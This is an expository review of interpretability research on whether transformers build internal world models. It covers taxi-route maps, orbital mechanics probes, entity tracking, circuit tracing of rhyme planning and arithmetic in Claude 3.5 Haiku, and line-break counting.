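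The detour test sometimes replaced a model's chosen turn with another legal one. When 10% of turns were replaced at random, the shortest-path model completed only 8% of its routes validly, while the random-walk model completed all of them. When 75% were replaced at random, the random-walk model's success rate fell to 74%. At the same 75% rate, it fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal turn the model considered least likely.

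Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map". They found a similar gap in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues fixed the arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21.

### The map inside the random-walk model

All these tests use only outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection $v$, they took the average activation $c_v$ when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average $\bar c$ to get a direction $u_v = c_v - \bar c$. They then predicted the taxi's location on new rides by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the activation at layer 18. For 99.6% of intersections, the prediction was right at least 90% of the time.

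They then tried to "teleport" the taxi. Suppose the destination is one move north of intersection $X$ and one move east of intersection $T$. With the taxi at $X$, they changed the activation at layer 11 to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

If the model uses this information to choose its turns, it should now go east instead of north. The edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94.0% of the testable intersections. In a set of 200 trials, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 8% for edits that used the directions of random intersections.

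A network could pass this test by storing the legal turns at each intersection without storing where they lead. To test whether the model had stored these connections, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the activation direction for one intersection, gave the model a move, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next position. Out of 4,516 candidates, the correct neighbour came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In ordinary rides, linear probes also identified where legal moves led, including moves the taxi did not make. They were correct for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of their training.

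The model also relies on a running estimate of its location, carried forward from token to token much as an observer updates a belief state, although a transformer could in principle recompute its location from the full list of moves. When the researchers removed location information from earlier tokens on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping this information in only the six most recent of those tokens brought accuracy back to 91.7%.

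Reaching a destination requires more than knowing the streets. Beckmann and colleagues found a two-dimensional "goal compass" in the residual stream that encodes the direction of the destination, with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

### Why a good map can give bad directions

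The model stores 4,516 intersection directions in a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. About 244 dimensions account for 90% of the directions' variance. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1°, a cosine of about 0.67.

Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 300. It also registers at about 200 along the nearest neighbour's direction, so the true intersection leads by only about 100. Interference that favours the neighbour by more than that will make the wrong intersection more active. If the signal weakens to 150, the lead falls to about 50, and half as much interference is enough.

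Beckmann and colleagues found that this happens mostly in situations that are rare in the training data. The routes used to draw the map connected points a median of 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training routes. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of those used to draw the map, but accounted for 57.4% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. The signal for the current intersection was much weaker in these states. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal move by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

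When the model confuses two intersections, the mistake is often harmless, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. A move that is legal at the wrong intersection is therefore usually legal at the right one, and the model can recover its position from earlier tokens.

The low compression score also had a different cause from the one the test assumes. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. They could read the correct shared location from the model's activations for every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures came later, during the continuations. When the researchers lengthened the continuations by moving the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the location at the end of the original routes remained readable 99.8% of the time.

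This overturns the claim that the random-walk model lacks a map, but the finding that it navigates unreliably still stands. Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the success rate with adversarial detours only from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 0.524 to 0.691. Either weak position signals explain only part of the problem, or this way of strengthening them is too crude. Vafa and colleagues defined map recovery by which sequences a model generates, and the random-walk model still fails by that definition.

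Their verdict also looks right for the two models trained on more purposeful routes. Only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy version met the standard, compared with 99.6% in the random-walk model. Both models still tracked the direction of the destination. A model trained only on efficient routes can apparently do well by heading in roughly the right direction, without learning the streets in detail.

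### From Kepler to Newton

Another way to test a world model is to check whether it helps with a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. The model's predictions of new positions were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

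Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that applies far beyond planets:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $F$ is the gravitational force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. To see whether the transformer had learned anything like this law, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) to output the force on a planet. When they supplied the force at 1% of the points in our solar system, its predictions for the other points were poor.

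They then fine-tuned the model on many more systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The network does not necessarily follow these formulas. Symbolic regression always returns the best formula it can find, so a strange result may only mean that no simple formula fits. Mass also complicates the test, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so no model can infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the model the force at two points in every test system, which is enough to work out the product of the masses. The model still failed,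 even though only the distance was left to vary.

Their more general test fine-tunes a model on many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. A model that has learned the state should then give the same answer for any two sequences that lead to the same state. In one experiment, the state was a position on a line of five squares. Every model they tried always predicted a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.483 for consistency, compared with 0.782 for an LSTM, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Models fine-tuned to output Othello boards often gave a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the true one. Vafa and colleagues took this grouping of states by legal moves as a sign that the models had not learned the full state. Beckmann and colleagues later used the taxi model to show that a model can group states this way and still have a detailed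 map.

### Does the test destroy what it measures?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning erased the information the orbit test was meant to detect. They repeated the experiment but left the pretrained weights unchanged and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After fine-tuning all the weights, the correlation was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45.

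They trace the damage to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. During fine-tuning, information about speed and distance became weaker in the later layers. Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had learned beforehand. On simulated supernovas, which their networks predicted badly, the frozen probe reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.71 because the network learned the answer during the test.

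The frozen probe gives only a rough measure of force, with an average error of 24.5%. Internò and colleagues chose which layer to probe by its score on the same 50 test sets, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. They did not test whether the model uses this information when it predicts positions. Their result shows that force could be partly read from the model before fine-tuning, but Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model could apply its knowledge after learning a new task from limited data. A model that loses the relevant information while learning the task still fails that test.

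### Which law does prediction favour?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the causes of the failure in the training setup. Rounding coordinates to 7,000 separate tokens hides the fact that neighbouring positions are close together, because each token starts with an unrelated random vector. In the original orbit model, the best linear map from these vectors back to the coordinates had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. In simpler one-dimensional tests, they found that

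$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ is the number of possible values for a coordinate. Doubling $V$ therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality of map.

Liu and colleagues next gave transformers continuous coordinates. Small errors built up quickly when the models generated long orbits, but adding noise to the training inputs taught the models to correct for them. With this change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

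The models still did not favour Newton's law until the researchers limited how far back they could look. For small time steps, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{GM\,\mathbf r_t}{\lVert\mathbf r_t\rVert^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star and $\Delta t$ is the time between observations. With a context of two positions, linear probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$). With 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9, but probes for the shape and orientation of the ellipse reached 0.998. A short context thus favoured Newton's description of the orbit and a long one Kepler's.

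The long-context models also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. On this task, then, a model can predict well by learning Kepler's description instead of Newton's. Storing the force would do little to help a network that predicts only undisturbed orbits, just as the best predictor of the two coins does not need to represent the coins themselves.

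The evidence for a Newtonian model is also weaker than the $R^2$ suggests. By the formula above, the force is approximately a linear function of the next position and the two given ones, so a two-position model has to compute something close to the force to predict the next position. The earlier criteria for a world model exclude quantities that the task forces a network to output. Liu and colleagues also fixed the star's mass, which varied in the original data and cannot be determined from two positions. They used only probes, so they did not show that the models use either description.

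### Rewarding compact states

Changing the training objective is another way to encourage a coherent internal state. If a state is enough to predict the next token, and can be updated using only itself and the new token, then it must contain everything relevant to predicting the whole future. Ordinary training doesn't require a transformer's state to be updatable in this way, because attention always gives the model access to earlier tokens.

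Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add the missing condition to the training loss. A small extra network $f$ takes the transformer's final vector $h_t$ and the next token, and predicts the transformer's next final vector:

$$\hat h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

The loss adds two terms to the usual next-token term. One penalises the distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the actual $h_{t+1}$, and the other penalises differences between the token probabilities that the two vectors give. In the source that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit, a transformer could give the contexts "01" and "10" the same final vector, because they have the same next-token distribution. The new loss would penalise this, since $f$ could not predict the next vector correctly for both contexts.

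Teoh and colleagues prove that if the transformer and the extra network $f$ both predict perfectly, $h_t$ must be a belief state in the broad sense of a summary sufficient for predicting the future. The extra network is needed only during training.

They tested this method on the random-walk taxi data, along with a common alternative that trains the model to predict several future tokens at once. The number of effective dimensions measures how spread out the final vectors are:

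| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression | Effective dimensions | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next latent vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Even the ordinary next-token model did better in Teoh and colleagues' study than in the original, where its compression score was 0.50. Teoh and colleagues trained for six passes through the data instead of one, so the original model probably struggled partly because it had too little training. Predicting several tokens helped with detours as much as predicting the next vector did.

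Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller taxi models, one trained with next-latent prediction and one without, and found that this objective improved the internal map more than the behaviour. Probes for the connections between intersections were right 94.8% of the time with the objective and 81.9% without it, while success rates with adversarial detours were 78.5% and 77.5%.

The method made a larger difference on some tasks that require looking ahead. In Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, it raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8% when $f$ predicted one step ahead, and to 58.7% with eight steps, compared with 57.3% for predicting several tokens at once. In another task, the model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its arms. Only the first step is hard, because the rest of the path follows the chosen arm. Ordinary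 training supplies the correct earlier steps, so a model can get most of the path right without learning how to choose the arm. Next-latent prediction was the only method that solved nearly all cases for every graph shape tested.

On ordinary text, the benefits were small. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 59.2%, and perplexity on the main test text was slightly worse (10.88 compared with 10.52). But the extra network made generation up to 3.3 times as fast by proposing several tokens for the transformer to check together.

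Compact states can also merge things that should stay separate. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example with two routes, A–C–E and B–D–E. A small linear model trained to predict two steps ahead learned that E comes two steps after A. Because both C and D lead to E, this also strengthened the connection from A to D, even though D never follows A in the data. The paper's remedy, like next-latent prediction, keeps the predicted vectors close to those the model later computes.

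### Models that another program can use

If a network has learned the rules of its world accurately, we should be able to extract them and give them to a separate planning program. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, tried this with STRIPS, a long-established format for planning problems. A state is a set of facts that are true, and each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. If the preconditions hold in state $s$, action $a$ leads to

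$$s' = (s \cup \mathrm{add}(a)) \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)$$

For example, opening a door requires it to be unlocked, and locking it deletes that fact.

The training data contained only sequences of action names and labels for whether each action was possible, not the facts themselves. It provided more information than ordinary next-token prediction does, because it included impossible actions labelled as such.

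Whether a fact is true depends only on the most recent action that changed it. After the sequence "unlock, walk, lock, walk", a network deciding whether "open" is possible should attend to "lock" and ignore "unlock". Núñez-Molina and colleagues used an existing method called stick-breaking attention, which favours recent matches. If $S(i,j)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how relevant position $j$ is to position $i$, the attention weight is

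$$S'(i,j) = S(i,j)\prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}\bigl(1 - S(i,k)\bigr)$$

With scores of 0.9 for both "lock" and "unlock" and zero for "walk", "lock" gets a weight of 0.9 and "unlock" only 0.09.

They tried this form of attention in two networks. The first has a separate attention head for every fact, and its weights directly represent the preconditions and effects of each action. The second is an almost standard transformer, from which they extracted the rules after training. In tests on five planning problems, both yielded models that ordinary planning programs could use for a vast number of new starting points and goals. With 50 facts, each true or false, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) possible combinations. The first network was harder to train and needed more data, while the second learned its training data nearly perfectly and generalised well.

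Standard transformers without stick-breaking attention failed on sequences much longer than those in training, but rules extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences also worked on long ones. An explicit rule gives the same result however many actions came before it, whereas a network has to find the relevant earlier action again each time.

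## Evidence from models trained on ordinary text

Researchers who train a model on Othello games or taxi routes can check a probe by replaying the moves. Nobody has a comparable record of the facts that shaped a newspaper article, which is partly why Levinson's belief-like triangles in Gemma were hard to interpret.

Ordinary text also often contains the answer a probe is meant to find. If a program includes the number 7 and a probe decodes a variable's value as 7, the probe may only have detected the number in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured this problem on real Python programs. In three of four code models, probes recovered a variable's final value about three times as often as a random guess among all possible values would. But they were only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as a random choice among the values visible in the prompt,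 which would be right about 31% of the time. The models themselves were right 70–75% of the time, so they probably represented the values in a form that the probes missed.

### Maps and calendars

Probes can test whether a model represents facts that are absent from the prompt but can be checked in an encyclopedia. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 base models tens of thousands of news headlines and names of places, historical figures and artworks. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name or headline, then fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for everything else. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died. For places in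 New York City, most of them obscure, $R^2$ was only 0.36. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

A probe can learn to predict where places are even if the model doesn't represent their coordinates. Suppose the model only stores which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe can then learn from its training labels to put every French place in the centre of France, and it will score well. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was, so guessing gives 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164, and leaving out boroughs of New York raised it from 0.262 to 0.433. The probe usually placed a missing country in the right direction relative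 to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents space, since features for larger regions could have the same effect.

A later explanation of these maps needs no transformer at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embeddings, a much older kind of model that learns one fixed vector per word from counts of which words occur near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual frequencies, the vectors approximately satisfy

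$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The dot product of the vectors for January and February must therefore be about the same as that for June and July. Karkada and colleagues prove that this symmetry puts the twelve months on a circle. By the same reasoning, historical years lie on a curve and American states form a rough map. The researchers found all three shapes in word embeddings and in large language models.

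The circle survived even when they deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Their explanation is a hidden variable, the time of year $t$, that affects many words at once. Suppose word $i$ is most common at time $t_i$, and its frequency during the year is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\bigl[1 + 0.8\cos\bigl(2\pi(t - t_i)/12\bigr)\bigr]$$

with $t$ in months. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

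$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = 1 + 0.32\cos\bigl(2\pi(t_i - t_j)/12\bigr)$$

Suppose each word's frequency follows a yearly sine wave with an amplitude of 0.8 times its average (an invented value). Words whose peaks are a month apart then occur together 28% more often than chance, and words whose peaks are six months apart occur together 32% less often. "December" also occurs near "ski" and "August" near "beach", so the counts of month names near other words contain enough information to put the months in order.

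This weakens the case that a map inside a language model is evidence of anything more than word counting. Under the earlier criteria for a world model, a quantity that simple counts already reveal doesn't qualify. But the counts have this shape only because seasons and distances influence what people write, which also undermines the contrast between surface statistics and hidden causes.

A fixed vector for "May" can't show whether a sentence uses the word as a month or a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made this clear, a language model's representations of the months formed a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses statistics of the whole corpus to predict much of how a token's average representation changes between layers, and attributes the remaining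 change to computation specific to the context. Co-occurrence counts also explain less as training continues. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) trained models on child-directed speech with separate tokens for spoken words and for things in the surroundings. Early in training, how much an object's presence helped predict its name depended on how often the two had occurred together, but later improvements no longer followed those counts.

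### Keeping track of changes

A context can also describe a situation that changes. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested whether a model learns what individual commands do when it sees only their combined effect. The programs steer a robot around a grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turn left". Each of the 500,000 training examples gave five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turns each starting grid into its final grid, but never showed the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

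Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's internal states as it wrote commands for a robot. The probes predicted the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle after each command. A linear probe reached an average accuracy of 63%, and a small neural network with two hidden layers reached 82%. To check that the probes weren't computing the robot's state themselves, Jin and Rinard assigned different meanings to the same commands and trained new probes to predict the resulting states. A probe that did all the computation itself would learn either set of meanings equally well, but accuracy was lower for the invented ones.

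They also report that the model represents the robot's future states, but the evidence is thin. One command ahead, the best probe was right 79.2% of the time, while assuming that the robot's state would stay the same was right 83.9% of the time. Two commands ahead, the probe did slightly better than this assumption (77.3% compared with 75.6%).

These programs are much tidier than real code. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) points out that real programs branch on conditions that the text doesn't show, such as random numbers or replies from another computer. In those cases a model can't calculate the next state, so it needs a distribution over possible states, as in the hidden Markov models described earlier.

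The most detailed study of models trained on ordinary text and code is Tang, Zhao and colleagues' *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). They gave models the contents of seven boxes, a series of instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and finally the words "Box 1 contains the". They then fitted two kinds of probe to the last token in CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box were right almost 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. Probes for which box held each object were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. The model had collected the contents of the queried box and had no list of the others. Probes also failed to find updated contents at the earlier instructions, or a sequence of intermediate states in successive layers.

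The model therefore gathers the relevant facts in parallel when it reaches the question, rather than updating a picture of the boxes as it reads. Earlier research had shown how this works when the boxes' contents don't change. The model marks each object and its box with a signal for the order in which they were mentioned, and later attention heads use this signal to find the object and copy it. Tang and colleagues found a similar mechanism for adding objects. When an object is removed, the model attaches a tag to the object's name that makes the name less likely as an answer, whichever box the question is about.

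In the standard test this shortcut is harmless, because no object is ever in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted from it three situations in which models should wrongly leave an object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama (13B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
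| The text removes an object and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag at the best layer brought the missing object back in 59–74% of failures of the first two kinds, and in 24% and 50% of the third. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers found it inside the model before they knew about the failures. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (2026) similarly concluded that after a swap, the model changes the affected link locally instead of rebuilding the whole scene.

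By the definition used here, these models lack a world model of the boxes, because none of their internal variables update as the boxes change. The taxi model, however, carried its location forward from token to token. The texts may explain the difference, since the box instructions name every object they affect, while a list of turns never names an intersection. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects makes it less necessary for a model to track changes step by step.

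### What an attribution graph shows

A probe can only detect what researchers think to test for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduces a method that starts from the model's output and works backwards. Researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using a large set of features, at most a few hundred of which are active at any token. They then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

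For a single prompt, an attribution graph shows how the active features affect one another and the output. The strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect on $t$ of one unit of that activity. The connections into a feature add up exactly to its total input. This is possible because the method treats the attention weights for the prompt as fixed, and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation falls short.

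Both steps leave something unexplained. The graph shows what information attention moved, but not why the model attended to those positions. The error terms can also be large. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024, the transcoder had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a smaller test model, replacing the feed-forward layers entirely gave the same most probable token as the original model on only 50% of the prompts tested, which excluded easy ones. In one example graph, researchers could trace 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt, and the rest started in error terms.

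A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off, but the graph's predictions became much less accurate over several layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter.

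### Two steps to Austin, two routes to 95

In one of these examples, Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". That result would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" and "capital". But the graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin", so Haiku uses the two-step inference and this shortcut in parallel.

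Haiku also uses parallel routes for addition. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the sum at about 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This procedure gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. When asked how it did the sum, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, so it evidently has no access to the procedure it uses.

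*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already found something similar in other models and called it a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the two numbers and raise the logits of results that fit. These heuristics explained most of the models' arithmetic even early in training, so they weren't the remains of an earlier general method. The paper describes them as unrelated, which readers may naturally take as evidence against any real understanding of arithmetic.

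The Haiku results suggest a less negative reading. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also became active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model uses the same rule in sums and in citations, so it is doing more than recalling memorised answers, even if no single algorithm controls the whole calculation. As with the local rules in Othello, the result can still be wrong when one rule is slightly off.

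### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A poet who chooses a rhyme first can write a line that leads to it, and Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Haiku sometimes does this. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline between the two. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". Suppressing it at other tokens had no effect. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline, and Haiku ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right features.

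Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning more strictly. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write suitable words before it (backward planning). A simple test is to complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off that model's features for "accountant" made "an" less likely.

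In couplets, these models planned the rhyme in advance but did not adapt the words before it to fit. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but they suited it no better than the original words did.

Larger open models don't all plan either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme with a linear probe on the activation at the newline in the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested. They then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 (27B), up to 63% of the new lines followed the copied rhyme, although this average comes from five pairs of couplets and has a wide margin of error (48–78%). In Qwen3 (32B) and Llama 3.1 (70B),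 the effect was close to zero. Those models attend to the earlier rhyming word when they need it and don't use the information at the newline, even though the probe can read it.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma 3 to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline. This kind of planning doesn't depend only on model size. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering at the newline could change the rhyme in Gemma 2 (9B) but not in Llama 3.1 (8B).

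Models can write rhymes with or without choosing the rhyming word in advance, so we can't infer another model's method from Haiku's. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so a model acquires it only after it has run out of simpler ways to reduce its loss. In pretraining, the earlier words also always come from the training text, so a model never has to finish a line that it started badly. Training on a model's own output, as in reinforcement learning, may encourage more planning.

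### Counting characters to break a line

Much text in old emails and source code has a maximum line width. A person can see the end of the line approaching, but a model receives only tokens and must count characters. The width itself is a hidden variable. For example, if the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding a space and "fathers" would make 42, so the limit lies between 34 and 41. The second line has exactly 40, so the limit must be 40 or 41.

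In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prose with line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. The researchers know the relevant quantities exactly, so the task is almost as convenient to study as a board game, even though the model learned it from ordinary text.

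A linear probe predicted the number of characters so far in the line with an $R^2$ of 0.985. But the model's average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, not a straight line, and six dimensions capture 95% of the curve's variation. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would have to be very long to keep 150 values distinct, and a separate dimension for each count, which would take up too much of the residual stream.

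Storing the character count on a curve also makes it easy to compare with the line width. The model stores the width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that a count matches a slightly larger width. When the current line is almost full, such a head attends strongly to the previous newline. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the characters remaining, $r$.

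The model must also represent the length $\ell$ of the predicted next word. It represents $\ell$ and the remaining space $r$ in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits ($\ell \le r$) from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations distinguished real line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This score also reflects errors in predicting the next word.

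To test the explanation, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, and the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. Erasing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss on line breaks but hardly changed it on other tokens. These results satisfy nearly every part of the definition of a world model, though only for a very small part of the world. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how close the model comes to the best possible inference about the width.

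*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's activations with an ideal helix. The fit was good for counts from 20 to 150 ($R^2 = 0.69$) but poor when the range extended to 300 ($R^2 = 0.18$). Fine-tuning the model to match the helix raised $R^2$ in the narrower range to 0.93 and left an average error of 7.3 characters in placing line breaks. Fine-tuning it to place line breaks raised $R^2$ only to 0.73 but reduced the error to 4.6 characters. A close fit to the helix is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the model uses its activations.

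### When the likely answer wins

Language models also make errors that reflect what they learned to predict. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argued that a model trained on next-token prediction should do better on common tasks and probable answers, even when the question has one correct answer and probability is irrelevant. It tested this on tasks such as Pig Latin, acronyms and shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely series of words.

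Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The posterior odds of two possible answers are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Only one sentence produces the coded message, so an ideal decoder would give any other answer a probability of zero, whatever its prior. But suppose the network decodes imprecisely, so that the message favours the correct answer over a similar sentence by only 1,000 to 1. If the similar sentence is 5,000 times as common in ordinary text, the posterior odds favour the wrong answer by 5 to 1.

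On this reading, the model makes these errors because it uses the evidence imprecisely, rather than ignoring it, and then relies on a prior that would be sensible for most text. This is still a serious weakness in any task where the correct answer is unusual.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the correct answer was probable, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases. Later models have far surpassed both GPT-4 and o1, so these results are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. The argument about imprecise evidence and a strong prior applies to any model that still makes errors in such tasks.

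## How inference is extended over many tokens

Models such as o1 write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before each token, but each token it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so a chain of thought lets it spread a longer computation over many tokens.

### One pass has a fixed number of steps

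A transformer, like the eight-layer Othello network, has the same number of layers however many tokens or moves come before the prediction. A longer context gives each attention layer more to process in parallel. But if each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous step, the number of layers limits how many steps the network can complete in one pass.

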